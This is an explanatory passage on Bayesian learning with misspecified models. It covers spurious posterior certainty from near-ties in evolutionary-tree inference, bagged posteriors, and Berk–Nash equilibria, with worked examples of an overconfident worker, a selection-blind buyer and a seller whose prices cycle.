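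The size of the gap alone doesn't determine how long a near-tie will last. If we replace 0.6 with 0.4, which is just as far from the fair coin, the gap to 0.42 is still 0.0074. But both conjectures are now below 0.5 and give each outcome nearly the same probability, so the standard deviation per toss falls from 0.364 to 0.041. The total drift now equals the standard deviation of the total after 31 tosses instead of about 2,400, and Yang and Zhu find no strong support for the worse conjecture.

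The same pattern appears in regression. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) derive the variance of the log odds between two regression models that may both be wrong. The variance is larger when the two models' best approximations to the truth differ more, when each model has more flexibility that the other lacks, and when the models understate how much the data vary. A few very different models, chosen to cover the possibilities, are therefore more likely to produce unjustified certainty than a dense set of similar ones.

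Oelrich and colleagues also reanalyse two published studies. In one, the macroeconomists Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters compared nine versions of their model of the economy, a starting point for many central-bank models, and one version received a probability of 0.99. To see how much this result depended on the particular data, Oelrich and colleagues created 1,000 artificial datasets by resampling blocks of the original series. In 35% of them, one version received a probability above 0.99, but which version it was varied among five of the nine. Smets and Wouters seem not to have given the original 0.99 much weight, since they continued with the base version, which had a probability of 0.01.

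The other study used brain scans to infer in which of three regions speech signals enter a network, and gave one region a probability of 1.00. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the 25 subjects, a different region sometimes received conclusive support. These exercises show that the published probabilities greatly overstated how well the data could distinguish the models, though they don't show that the original winners were the wrong choice.

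### Evolutionary trees

The best-documented case comes from phylogenetics, the reconstruction of evolutionary trees. Biologists combine each possible tree with a model of how DNA changes and compare how well the combinations explain the sequences of living species. Many have used Bayesian methods for this since the 1990s, and the probabilities they get are often suspiciously high. Yang and Zhu recount that the first such calculation used only 739 sites (positions in the DNA) from five species of great apes and gave its preferred tree a probability of 0.9999. Researchers now commonly print the probability of a grouping only when it is below 100%. Yet different models, or different samples of species, can give near-certain support to trees that contradict one another.

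To find out whether ties could explain this, Yang and Zhu simulated DNA for four species that had all split from a common ancestor at once. Three trees group four species into two pairs, and here all three were equally wrong. Some sites in the simulated DNA changed faster than others, but the analysis assumed the same rate for every site, so its model of DNA change was wrong too. They simulated 1,000 datasets for each sequence length. The share in which one tree received more than 99% of the posterior probability rose from 8% with the shortest sequences to 97% with the longest.

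The false assumption about rates affects what kind of tie this is. Each tree has adjustable branch lengths, including an internal branch that separates the two pairs. If the best length for that branch were zero, all three trees would reduce to the same star shape and make the same predictions. In simulations of that kind, with three species, the probabilities varied from one dataset to another but did not all go to 0 or 1. With four species and the wrong rate assumption, the best-fitting internal branch had a small positive length, about 0.010 expected changes per site. The three trees then made different predictions, and a tie between trees that differ in this way drives the posterior to extremes.

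In a second simulation, one tree was true, but its internal branch was very short (0.002), and the assumption about rates was still wrong. The table gives the share of 1,000 datasets in which Yang and Zhu found a serious error.

| Sites | True tree receives less than 1% | A wrong tree receives more than 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
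| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

As with the conjectures 0.42 and 0.6, the errors become more common before they disappear. A researcher with 10,000 sites would be worse off than one with 1,000, and could not tell from the posterior.

The simulations show that near-ties are enough to produce spurious certainty, but not that they did so in any particular published tree. Yang and Zhu consider another explanation, that neighboring sites evolve together, so the models count the same information several times. They think this would affect protein-coding genes more than other DNA, but the evidence suggests the opposite. They conclude only that near-ties may be a major factor.

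Larger datasets have not solved the problem. Thomson and Brown (2022) report in *On the Need for New Measures of Phylogenomic Support* that studies of whole genomes routinely find near-complete confidence in conflicting trees. One of their own analyses gave a probability of 1.0 to turtles being the closest relatives of alligators and crocodiles, while other studies placed turtles elsewhere, often with similar support. They argue that the usual measures of support, including the standard non-Bayesian one, have become "nearly meaningless statistics that primarily reflect data set size".

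This can also happen without a tie, when the model's errors make a wrong tree the closest conjecture. More data of the same kind will then never correct the mistake. *Are interphylum spiralian relationships resolvable?* gives a likely example from the spiralians, a large group of animals that includes molluscs and flatworms. The study simulated sequences from unresolved trees, but a model that wrongly treated all sites alike significantly supported placing the root at the flatworms. When the simulation covered the spiralians alone, an adequate model found no significant difference between the 15 possible arrangements. Overconfidence can also have other causes. *The structure of deviations from maximum parsimony for densely-sampled data* tests five methods on simulated sequences from closely related organisms and finds that all five overestimate the support for groupings. The widely used Bayesian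 program MrBayes is the second most overconfident, apparently because it favors trees that need fewer mutations than actually occurred.

### Averaging over resampled data

One remedy is to add the missing conjecture. The tie disappears if the list includes the fair coin, or the tree in which all species split at once. Yang and Zhu object that such a tree may be biologically implausible and that the results then depend heavily on its prior. Another remedy is to keep the same list but change how the agent uses the data.

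*Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2020) develops an earlier proposal of this kind. From a record of N observations, the agent draws M at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It computes an ordinary posterior from this sample, repeats the procedure about 100 times, and averages the posteriors. "Bagging" is short for "bootstrap aggregating", the general name for averaging over resampled data.

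In the earlier tie between 0.25 and 0.75, 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses give ordinary posterior odds of 3¹⁰⁰ to 1 for 0.75. If M is also 10,000, heads outnumber tails in the artificial records by an average of 100, with a standard deviation of about 100, so tails outnumber heads in roughly 16% of the records. The posterior is close to 0 or 1 in nearly every record, so the average posterior probability for 0.75 is about 84%. If M is 1,000, the average excess of heads is 10, with a standard deviation of about 32, and the average posterior probability falls to about 62%.

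Huggins and Miller prove more generally that when two conjectures tie, the ordinary posterior probability of either one ends up near 0 in half of all large datasets and near 1 in the other half. When M equals N, the bagged posterior probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If M grows more slowly than N but faster than √N, it goes to one half for any prior that gives both conjectures positive probability. The coin forecast then returns to the correct value of 0.5.

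Bagging also reduces confident errors in near-ties. Suppose the accumulated drift has reached two standard deviations, as it does for 0.6 against 0.3 after about 350 tosses. In the limit that Huggins and Miller study, the ordinary posterior is nearly certain of the worse conjecture in about one dataset in 44. By their formula for M equal to N, the bagged posterior gives the better conjecture a probability below 10% in about one dataset in 2,000.

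Huggins and Miller tested the method on DNA from 13 whale species and a hippopotamus, using five models of sequence change. For each model they found the smallest set of trees with 99% of the probability, and they measured how much each pair of sets overlapped. With ordinary posteriors, the simplest model's set overlapped with any other by at most 0.2%. With bagged posteriors every pair overlapped, typically by 30% to 50%. Bagging also improved the agreement between results from two halves of the DNA. Models can agree simply because they spread probability over a great many trees, so Huggins and Miller compared the bagged results with the ordinary posterior of the most flexible DNA model. With bagging, four of the five models still gave substantial probability to the two trees that posterior favored.

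The method requires about 100 posteriors instead of one, although a computer can calculate them in parallel. The theory covers only independent observations. The method also makes the agent more cautious when caution is unnecessary. After 1,000 typical tosses of a fair coin, the ordinary posterior leaves practically no doubt that 0.6 is better than 0.3, but bagging with M equal to N^0.75, about 178 tosses, gives 0.6 a probability of only about 92%. Huggins and Miller suggest N^0.95 as a default and N^0.75 when the models are probably far from the truth and data are plentiful.

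Later work has mostly been about continuous parameters, where the aim is to get the margin of error right instead of choosing between separate conjectures. Huggins and Miller extended their method to this problem in *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors* (2023), which finds it especially useful for stability when there are many parameters. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023) objects that the bagged margins can be too wide or too narrow depending on M, and proposes a different correction that needs no resampling. *Variational bagging* (2025) accepts that the margins are too wide when M equals N, but treats this as an error on the safe side and shows how to choose M to make them approximately right.

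## When actions shape the data: find the Berk–Nash equilibria

Many agents, unlike one watching a coin land, help produce the data they learn from. A shop sees how many customers buy at the price it charges, and a worker sees the results of their own effort. The agent's belief determines its action, the action determines the data, and the data determine which conjecture is closest, which in turn changes the belief. To predict where such an agent ends up, we look for combinations of belief and behavior that reproduce themselves. These are called Berk–Nash equilibria, after Berk's theorem about beliefs and John Nash's idea of an equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by acting differently.

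### Weighting the divergence by behavior

When actions matter, a conjecture has to give the probability of each observation after each action, and so does the true law. Each conjecture therefore has a separate KL divergence for every action, and it may describe the results of one action perfectly and those of another badly. Learning depends on the average over the actions that the agent takes. If σ(a) is the share of the time that the agent takes action a, the action-weighted divergence of a conjecture C is

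K(σ, C) = the sum over all actions a of σ(a) × (KL divergence of C from the true law after action a)

The earlier argument about drift still applies. While the agent follows σ, the log posterior odds of A to B drift by K(σ, B) − K(σ, A) per observation. An action the agent never takes has zero weight, so a conjecture can be badly wrong about that action's results and still be the closest.

Esponda and Pouzo define the equilibrium by two conditions. A pattern of behavior σ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief over the conjectures such that

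1. every action the agent takes under σ maximizes its expected payoff given that belief, and
2. the belief gives positive probability only to conjectures with the smallest K(σ, C).

If the list of actions is finite, we can check them one at a time. For each action, we find the conjecture closest to the data it produces and check whether the action is the best choice for an agent certain of that conjecture. If several conjectures tie for closest, the action passes if it is the best choice under some division of belief among them. Sometimes no single action passes, and the only equilibrium has the agent dividing its time between actions.

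### An overconfident worker

Esponda and Pouzo illustrate the definition with a worker who overestimates their own ability. Suppose the worker's output is (ability + effort) × return, plus Gaussian noise with variance 1, and that the true ability and return are both 1. The worker is sure that their ability is 2 but doesn't know the return, r, and considers the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 possible. Under each conjecture, average output at effort a is (2 + a) × r, whereas the true average is 1 + a. The true return is among the five values, but every conjecture is false because each assumes the wrong ability.

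Effort a costs a²/2. A worker who is certain of r expects a payoff of (2 + a)r − a²/2, which is largest when a = r. A worker who is unsure of r sets effort equal to the average of r under their belief. The true average payoff is 1 + a − a²/2, so the best effort is 1, with a payoff of 1.5.

Because the noise has the same variance under every conjecture, each divergence is half the squared difference between predicted and true average output. The true average is 2 at an effort of 1 and 1.6 at an effort of 0.6.

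| Return r | Predicted output at effort 1 | Divergence at effort 1 | Predicted output at effort 0.6 | Divergence at effort 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.980 | 0.52 | 0.583 |
| 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.320 | 1.04 | 0.157 |
| 0.6 | 1.80 | 0.020 | 1.56 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2.40 | 0.080 | 2.08 | 0.115 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.500 | 2.60 | 0.500 |

A worker who starts at the right effort of 1 produces 2 on average. If ability were 2, that output would imply a return of 2/3, and the closest value on the list is 0.6. The worker therefore comes to believe the return is 0.6 and lowers effort to 0.6. At that effort, 0.6 is still the closest conjecture, so the worker has no reason to change effort again. This is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, with an average payoff of 1.42, compared with 1.5 at the right effort.

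It is also the only equilibrium. The worker always chooses an effort between 0.2 and 1, and 0.6 is the closest conjecture throughout that range, so belief goes to 0.6 from any prior that gives 0.6 some probability. Even a worker who starts out 96% sure of the true return, with 1% on each of the other values, will typically give up the true value within about ten observations, because the true return combined with the wrong ability overpredicts output by 1 at every effort.

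The process ends after one step on this short list, but it takes longer if r can take any value in a range. The best-fitting return at effort a is (1 + a)/(2 + a), so a worker who starts at effort 1 and keeps each effort long enough to learn from it will drop to 0.667, then to 0.625 and 0.619, and settle at 0.618. Each cut in effort makes ability a larger part of the output the worker expects. The overestimate of ability then matters more, and the worker needs an even lower return to explain the disappointing output.

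Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, call such learning self-defeating. They study overconfident agents whose results depend on their ability and on an outside factor, such as the return to effort, that affects the best action. The agent's beliefs about this factor converge under weak conditions. But in a broad class of situations, even an agent who starts with the correct belief becomes too pessimistic, changes behavior, gets worse results and becomes more pessimistic still. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* supports the theory with a laboratory study in which biased participants formed increasingly mistaken beliefs. In some cases, the chance to experiment and gather information made matters worse.

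Underconfidence does less damage than overconfidence. According to *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, an underconfident agent's mistakes are self-limiting. In the worker example, a worker who believes their ability is 0.5 first raises effort from 1 to 1.333, which is as far from the best effort as the overconfident worker's 0.667. But higher effort makes ability a smaller part of expected output, so the next step lowers effort to 1.273, and it settles at about 1.281. Both workers have an average payoff of 1.444 after the first step. The overconfident worker's payoff then falls to 1.427, while the underconfident worker's rises to 1.461.

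### Why behavior can settle only at an equilibrium

An agent's behavior can settle only at a Berk–Nash equilibrium, which is the main reason to look for one. The proof is short when there are finitely many actions and every conjecture gives positive probability to every possible outcome. Suppose that from some time on the agent always takes the same action, a*. Earlier observations add a fixed amount to the log odds, just as a different prior would. From then on, the drift in the log odds between any two conjectures depends only on their divergences for a*. Belief therefore concentrates on the conjectures closest for a*, which is the second condition in the definition.

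The agent's decision to stay with a* may depend on what it has already seen, so the results of a* might be an unrepresentative sample. We can treat the outcomes as if an endless sequence had been drawn in advance for each action, with the agent seeing the next outcome in the sequence each time it takes that action. The law of large numbers holds for each sequence with probability one, so it holds no matter how the agent decides when to act.

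The first condition follows from the agent's choices. At every late date, a* has the highest expected payoff under the current posterior, and expected payoffs change continuously with the posterior. If there is a single closest conjecture, the posterior converges to certainty in it, so a* must be optimal for an agent that is certain of it. If several conjectures tie, the posterior may keep changing, but along some sequence of dates it approaches a belief over the tied conjectures, and a* must be optimal under that belief.

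Esponda and Pouzo prove a version for several players whose payoffs include small random disturbances, which make the probability of each action change smoothly with beliefs. If the players' intended behavior converges with positive probability, its limit is a Berk–Nash equilibrium of the disturbed game. The theorem doesn't guarantee that behavior will converge, or that players can reach every equilibrium. A partial converse holds if the players make mistakes that shrink over time. It covers any equilibrium in which the conjectures tied for closest agree about the results of the actions taken. For each such equilibrium, some priors and rules of behavior lead to it with probability one.

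So far the agent has cared only about its current payoff. An agent that also cares about the future might take a worse action now to learn something, but its usual action is still a Berk–Nash equilibrium if the same proviso about ties holds. When the closest conjectures agree about the results of that action, the agent can learn nothing more from it. If the agent still prefers it to alternatives that might be informative, it must also prefer it on current payoff alone.

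### When an equilibrium exists

Esponda and Pouzo also prove that every game with finitely many actions and outcomes has at least one Berk–Nash equilibrium, under a few conditions on the conjectures. For a finite list of conjectures, the only condition is that each one give positive probability to every outcome that can occur after each action. The usual proof that a Nash equilibrium exists doesn't work here, because it requires any mixture of two best responses to be a best response too. The mixture may not be one when the two responses are best for different beliefs. Esponda and Pouzo instead add small random disturbances to the payoffs, find a belief that reproduces itself, and let the disturbances shrink to zero.

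They also give a two-conjecture example of what can go wrong without the requirement. To give the example concrete costs, suppose an agent can use machine A, which fails in a quarter of its runs, or machine B, which fails in three quarters. A run of A costs 0.5 whether or not it fails, and a run of B costs 1 if it fails and nothing otherwise. One conjecture is that A never fails and B fails three quarters of the time, which makes A cheaper. The other is that each machine fails a quarter of the time, which makes B cheaper.

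If the agent ever uses A, the first conjecture has an infinite divergence because it rules out A's failures. The second conjecture is then closest, and it implies that the agent should use only B. But if the agent uses only B, the first conjecture describes the data perfectly, and it implies that the agent should use A. So there is no equilibrium, even one in which the agent divides its time between the machines.

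Behavior can still settle. Once the agent has seen A fail, it gives the first conjecture zero probability and uses B forever. It believes that B fails a quarter of the time, but B actually fails three quarters of the time, exactly as the first conjecture says. So the theorem that behavior settles only at an equilibrium also needs the requirement of positive probabilities. If the first conjecture gives A a failure rate of 0.01 instead of zero, an equilibrium exists. In that equilibrium, the agent uses A about 48% of the time, so the two conjectures fit the data equally well, and it gives each conjecture a probability of one half, so the machines seem equally costly.

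### A buyer who ignores selection

Overconfidence is only one source of false conjectures. In a model Ignacio Esponda published in 2008, a buyer offers a price for a good of unknown quality, and the seller accepts if the good is worth no more than that to them. Higher prices therefore attract better goods, but the buyer thinks their quality does not depend on the price.

Suppose the sellers' valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 1,000, and each good is worth 300 more to the buyer than to its seller. At a price of x, the goods the buyer gets are worth, on average, x/2 + 300. The best price is 300. At that price, 30% of sellers accept, the average purchase is worth 450, and the buyer makes an average profit of 45 per offer.

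The buyer learns what a good is worth only after buying it. Their conjectures include every possible distribution of values, but in each one the distribution is the same at all prices. The closest conjecture is therefore the true distribution among the goods they buy. At a price of 300, the buyer comes to expect a value of 450 and thinks that a lower offer would get equally good goods, though less often. Given that belief, the best price is 225. But the goods on sale at 225 are worth only 412.5 on average, so the buyer lowers the price again. The process ends at 200, where the average purchase is worth 400 and 200 is the best price for a buyer who expects 400. The average profit there is 40.

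The result depends on both the bias and what the buyer observes. Esponda and Pouzo also consider a buyer who learns the value of every good, including those that stay unsold. In this example, that buyer would learn that the average good is worth 800 and would offer 400, assuming that the goods on sale at that price are of average quality. With the same mistaken view of prices, the buyer offers too little under one kind of feedback and too much under the other, though the average profit is 40 in both cases.

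### Games with several players

In a game, each player's results also depend on what the others do. Each player has their own list of conjectures, and each conjecture's divergence depends on everyone's behavior, because that behavior determines the data. A Berk–Nash equilibrium is a set of behaviors, one for each player, in which each player's behavior is optimal under a belief that covers only the conjectures with the smallest divergence on that player's list. In the simplest version, the players know how often the others take each action and are wrong only about the consequences. The definition also assumes that no player tries to influence what the others learn.

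Esponda and Pouzo describe a model by Ba and Gindin in which two overconfident workers affect each other's output. Suppose each worker's output is 1 + a₁ + a₂ + a₁a₂ plus noise, where a₁ and a₂ are the workers' efforts, and each worker's cost is the square of their own effort. An overconfident worker thinks the first term is 2 and attributes the shortfall to a low return on the whole sum. With correct beliefs, both would choose an effort of 1. If only one is overconfident and the other keeps working at 1, the overconfident worker settles at 0.78. If both are overconfident, each settles at 0.54, because each worker's lower effort makes the other's effort less productive and leads the other to underestimate the return even more.

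*Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games* (Zhu and Han, 2026) applies the definition to larger groups. In its model, each agent's costs depend on its neighbors' actions, but the agent observes only a noisy total of their effects. If every agent treats that total as a fixed background, each learns the correct average, and they all act as they would in a Nash equilibrium. Zhu and Han state that behavior departs from Nash equilibrium if agents track only some of the neighbors that affect their costs, but their own condition on beliefs doesn't seem to support this. Each agent predicts the total by multiplying the average action of the neighbors it tracks by a coefficient. As long as that average isn't zero, the best-fitting coefficient makes the prediction equal to the true total effect, and the agent again responds correctly. Behavior would depart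 from Nash equilibrium only if something prevented an exact fit, which could happen if one coefficient had to fit several different patterns of activity.

### Comparison with Nash and self-confirming equilibrium

In both Nash and Berk–Nash equilibria, each player acts optimally given their beliefs. Nash equilibrium also requires those beliefs to be correct about the results of every action. Self-confirming equilibrium, which Battigalli introduced in 1987 and Fudenberg and Levine in 1993, requires beliefs to be correct only about what the player observes. For example, someone who wrongly thinks a restaurant is bad will never eat there, so they will never discover the mistake. Berk–Nash equilibrium requires only that players believe the closest conjectures on their lists, which may be wrong even about what the players observe.

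Esponda and Pouzo show that if each player's list contains the truth, every Berk–Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming. If the closest conjectures also agree about the results of all actions, including those that nobody takes, every Berk–Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

A person with a correct list can find out about the restaurant by going there a few times, but the overconfident worker gains nothing from similar experiments. Even if the worker alternated between efforts of 0 and 1 to measure the return, 0.6 would remain the closest conjecture, because every conjecture contains the same mistake about ability.

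Still, an agent with a false list may act exactly as it would with correct beliefs. In Esponda and Pouzo's example of a progressive tax, income is effort plus Gaussian noise, the tax is a quarter of the square of income, and effort costs half its square. The best effort is 2/3. A taxpayer who thinks that everyone pays a fixed percentage of income learns the average tax rate, mistakes it for the rate on additional income, and works too much, at an effort of 0.8. A second taxpayer thinks that the tax is a fixed amount plus a constant rate on income. This model is also false, but the best-fitting line has the correct average slope at the effort they choose, so they choose the best effort of 2/3.

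### When equilibrium data contradict the belief

In the overconfident worker's equilibrium, the conjecture 0.6 predicts an average output of 1.56, but the true average is 1.60. The difference is small compared with the noise, but after 2,500 observations it amounts to two standard errors. Formenti's master's thesis, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (August 2026), generalizes this into a criticism of Berk–Nash equilibrium. If the smallest action-weighted divergence is above zero, every conjecture the agent believes mispredicts the results of some action the agent takes, so enough data from the equilibrium itself can show that the conjecture is false.

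Whether this happens depends on the list. If the return can take any value in a range, the worker's effort and believed return both settle at 0.618. The worker then predicts an average output of 2.618 × 0.618 = 1.618, which is exactly the true average. The mistake about ability would show only at other efforts, so the worker's belief is correct about everything they observe.

Formenti also objects that players in a Berk–Nash equilibrium never suspect that their lists might be wrong, although the economist studying them knows it. In the thesis's alternative, players may hold only conjectures that correctly predict the distribution of what they observe, and they treat even these as approximations. To judge an action under a conjecture, a player considers other ways the opponents might behave. For each one, the player takes the expected payoff and adds a penalty that grows with the distance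 from the conjecture. The lowest total is the action's value under that conjecture, and the player then combines these values across conjectures.

This caution can rule out ordinary Nash equilibria. In one of Formenti's examples, a player chooses between a sure payoff of 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1 if the opponent plays left and 0 if right. If the opponent plays each half the time, the two options have the same expected payoff, and there is a Nash equilibrium in which the player uses both. When the penalty is the squared change in the probability of left, the cautious value of the gamble is 0.25, so the player always takes the sure payoff. Formenti proves that equilibria of the new kind exist if the penalty varies continuously or is proportional to the KL divergence.

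The criticism is correct about the fit, but the alternative doesn't predict what a Bayesian agent with a fixed list of false conjectures will end up believing. It excludes every conjecture that the data contradict, which would leave the observer of the fair coin with no conjectures. The thesis also leaves out the learning process, whereas the conditions for a Berk–Nash equilibrium follow from Bayes' rule and the agent's choices.

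## Check whether behaviour settles at all: cycling between conjectures

If an agent's behaviour settles, it settles at a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but it may never settle. The standard example is a monopolist who learns about demand from its own sales. Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, showed that if the monopolist's conjectures include the true demand curve, its price converges to the best one. In his example, without that curve among the conjectures, the price never stops changing.

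### A seller who can't keep to a price

In Esponda and Pouzo's version of this example, the seller can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one. Suppose sales also vary with Gaussian noise of variance 1, the goods cost nothing to make, and the seller cares only about current revenue. Two conjectures are then enough to produce the cycle.

| | Sales at 2 | Sales at 10 | Revenue at 2 | Revenue at 10 |
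|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 34 | 2 | 68 | 20 |
| Conjecture A | 34 | 10 | 68 | 100 |
| Conjecture B | 30 | 2 | 60 | 20 |

Each conjecture predicts sales correctly at the price the other recommends, but not at the price it recommends itself. A seller who believes A charges 10 and expects to sell 10 units, but sells about 2, as B predicts. With a variance of 1, the divergence is half the squared error, so each period at this price favors B by 8²/2 = 32 nats on average. A seller who believes B charges 2 and expects to sell 30 units, but sells about 34, as A predicts, so each period at this price favors A by 4²/2 = 8 nats on average. Neither price is an equilibrium, so the seller can't settle on either.

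The seller is indifferent between the prices when A has a probability of 5/9, or log odds of 0.22. It charges 10 when the probability is higher and 2 when it is lower. The table leaves out the noise and shows a seller who starts with equal priors.

| Period | Log odds of A to B | Probability of A | Price charged | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | +8 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.9997 | 10 | −32 |
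| 3 | −24 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 | +8 |
| 4 | −16 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | +8 |
| 5 | −8 | 0.0003 | 2 | +8 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | +8 |
| 7 | 8 | 0.9997 | 10 | −32 |

On average, one period at the high price reverses the change in the log odds from four periods at the low price. The changes have standard deviations of 4 nats at the low price and 8 at the high one, and this noise makes the cycle irregular but doesn't alter the long-run proportions. If σ is the share of periods at the high price, the log odds change by an average of 8(1 − σ) − 32σ per period. This average must go to zero, because whenever the log odds are far from zero, the prices the seller chooses move them back. The share of periods at the high price therefore converges to 1/5.

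Reversals come every few periods here, whereas in an exact tie without actions they become rare as the log odds wander further and further. Even so, the seller gives one of the conjectures more than 99% probability in roughly four periods out of five. Its average revenue is 58.4, compared with the 68 it would earn by always charging 2.

### What the mixed equilibrium describes

A share of 1/5 is also the seller's only Berk–Nash equilibrium. At that share, A and B have the same action-weighted divergence, 6.4 nats, and a belief of 5/9 on A makes both prices optimal. The seller never randomizes, although people in game theory often read such a mixture as deliberate randomizing. In every period it charges the price that looks better, which is the high price 1/5 of the time. The belief of 5/9 describes the seller even less well, because its actual belief keeps jumping across that value without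 staying near it.

Esponda and Pouzo let the seller consider a continuum of demand curves of the form

average sales = α − β × price

with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. The true averages would require α = 42 and β = 4, which is outside both ranges. Conjecture A is the curve with α = 40 and β = 3, and B is the one with α = 37 and β = 3.5. Again neither price is an equilibrium, but the high price now has an equilibrium share of only 1/36. With intermediate curves available, an occasional period at the high price is enough to move the closest conjecture to α = 40 and β = 10/3, which predicts a revenue of 66.7 at both prices. A seller who charged 10 as often as one period in five would find that the closest curve clearly favored 2.

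The seller loses much less revenue with the longer list. At a share of 1/36, the seller's average revenue is also 66.7, exactly what it expects. When the seller can adjust β freely, the best fit makes the price-weighted prediction errors average zero, so predicted revenue equals actual revenue on average. The seller's belief can settle too. As the share approaches 1/36, the posterior concentrates on one curve, and the seller keeps switching prices only because it is almost indifferent between them.

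The two versions differ in whether weak identification holds. This is the earlier condition that the conjectures tied for closest agree about the results of every action the agent uses. If the seller with the continuum charged only 10, many curves would tie. Their predictions for the low price would range from 26.8 to 30, but weak identification would hold because they all predict sales of 2 at the price of 10. It also holds at the share of 1/36, where a single curve is closest. With only A and B, it fails at the share of 1/5, because the two conjectures tie but disagree about sales at both prices.

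When the shares of the actions converge and weak identification holds at the limit, the limit is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Without weak identification, the limit is guaranteed only to be a generalized Berk–Nash equilibrium, which requires each action in use to be optimal under some belief over the closest conjectures but allows a different belief for each action. In the cycle between A and B, belief in A justifies the high price and belief in B justifies the low one, which is closer to what happens than a constant belief of 5/9. Here both definitions give the same share, but they can differ when there are more than two actions.

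### Following the shares instead of the actions

The log-odds argument works for two conjectures, but longer lists need a more general method. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) track the share of time the agent has spent on each action. They first show that the posterior eventually concentrates on conjectures that are close to the best fit for the shares so far, whether or not those shares ever settle. The past shares therefore approximately determine the belief, so we no longer have to follow it separately. The belief determines the next action, which then changes the shares.

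After t periods, one more action moves the shares only 1/(t + 1) of the way toward that action. Esponda and colleagues therefore measure time on a clock that advances by 1/t in period t, so it runs roughly like the logarithm of t. On this clock, the shares σ eventually move almost like a solution of

dσ/ds ∈ ΔF(σ) − σ

where s is the time on the clock. F(σ) is the set of actions that are optimal under some belief over the conjectures closest at σ, and ΔF(σ) is the set of all ways to divide time among them. In words, the shares always move toward whatever the agent would now choose. The formula is a differential inclusion and not an ordinary differential equation because an indifferent agent could go more than one way. The points where the shares can stay put are the generalized equilibria.

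For the seller with a continuum of curves, the share of periods at the high price rises whenever it is below 1/36 and falls whenever it is above. Every path reaches 1/36 within a fixed time on the clock, so the actual share converges to 1/36 with probability one. This can take many ordinary periods. If the seller charges 10 in each of the first 100, the share can't fall to 1/36 before period 3,600.

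In another of Esponda and colleagues' examples, the agent doesn't realize that its action affects the outcome. The outcome is 1 with probability 3/4 after the first action and 1/4 after the second. The first action pays 1 if the outcome is 0, and the second pays 1 if the outcome is 1. Repeating either action makes the other look better, and the agent eventually takes each half the time. It comes to believe that the outcome is 1 half the time, which is right on average, so it expects either action to pay 0.5. Each actually pays 0.25 on average. An agent can therefore mispredict its own payoff even when its beliefs and the share of time it spends on each action have settled.

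Even the share of time the agent spends on each action can keep cycling. Esponda and colleagues add a third action and choose the agent's decision rule so that heavy use of the first action leads to the second, heavy use of the second to the third, and heavy use of the third back to the first. The only equilibrium gives each action a third of the time, but the shares move away from it and follow a loop. Each trip around the loop takes about the same time on the logarithmic clock, so it takes more periods than the last by a roughly constant factor. The agent can therefore stick with one action for a very long time without having settled.

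Esponda and colleagues prove that the belief converges instead of cycling if the conjectures form a single continuous range, every pattern of behavior has exactly one closest conjecture, and there are only finitely many conjectures the belief could settle on. Actions may still alternate, as in the two-action example. Actions also converge if higher beliefs lead to higher actions, higher actions lead to higher beliefs, and the agent is never indifferent at a single-action equilibrium. The overconfident worker and the buyer who ignores selection both meet these conditions. For continuous actions, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) prove that beliefs and actions both converge in models where a single number summarizes the agent's belief.

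So a useful first check is whether taking an action more often makes it look better or worse to the agent. Each of the seller's prices looks worse the more the seller uses it, so the seller can't keep either. Stable shares don't show that behaviour has settled, because an action's share can go to one while the agent still tries something else at longer and longer intervals.

### Ruling out actions without solving the dynamics

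Solving a differential inclusion becomes difficult when there are many actions. Esponda and Pouzo (2025), in *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, offer a bound on long-run actions that is often easier to calculate. It adapts rationalizability from game theory, which repeatedly discards actions that no reasonable belief could justify. For a single agent, the procedure starts with all the actions and keeps those that are optimal under some belief over the closest conjectures for some mixture of the current actions. It repeats this step with the remaining actions until it removes no more. With probability one, every action the agent takes infinitely often survives, whether or not behavior converges.

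The overconfident worker shows how the bound can tighten. Suppose the return to effort can take any value from 0 to 1, so the worker's effort is also between 0 and 1. The best-fitting return at effort a is (1 + a)/(2 + a), which rises from 0.5 to 0.667 as effort goes from 0 to 1. A mixture of efforts gives a weighted average of these returns, so only efforts from 0.5 to 0.667 survive the first round. The next round leaves 0.6 to 0.625, and the one after that leaves 0.615 to 0.619. In the limit only 0.618 remains. Esponda and Pouzo show that behaviour converges with probability one when a single action survives, so here we can prove convergence without studying the worker's beliefs over time.

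The same procedure never rules out either price for the seller, because charging only 10 justifies a price of 2 and charging only 2 justifies a price of 10. The bound is then correct, but it provides no information about the share of 1/5.

### Patient agents who keep experimenting

A second cause of endless change is a patient agent's wish to learn. *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) works out the long-run beliefs and actions of agents with two conjectures, including patient agents. It also gives a three-action example in which beliefs converge if the agent is myopic, caring only about its current payoff, but may not converge if the agent is patient.

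For example, an agent chooses each period between a safe job that pays 1.2 and two ventures, X and Y, whose returns have Gaussian noise with variance 1. Under conjecture A, X pays 2 on average and Y pays 0. Under conjecture B, the reverse is true. Both ventures actually pay 0.5 on average. Since 0.5 is closer to 0 than to 2, each period in X favours B by 1 nat on average, and each period in Y favours A by the same amount.

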